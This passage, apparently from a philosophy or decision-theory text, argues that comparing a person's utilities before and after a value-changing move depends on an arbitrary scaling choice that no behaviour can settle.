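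However, the two figures are on different scales. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change the preferences it represents. If the analyst halves the utilities she would have after moving, the 9 becomes 4.5 and staying looks better. None of her choices, before or after moving, could show which scale is right. Somebody has to decide how to compare the lives of two people with different values, however the diagram is drawn. Using only her present values avoids the comparison but ignores what she will care about for the rest of her life.
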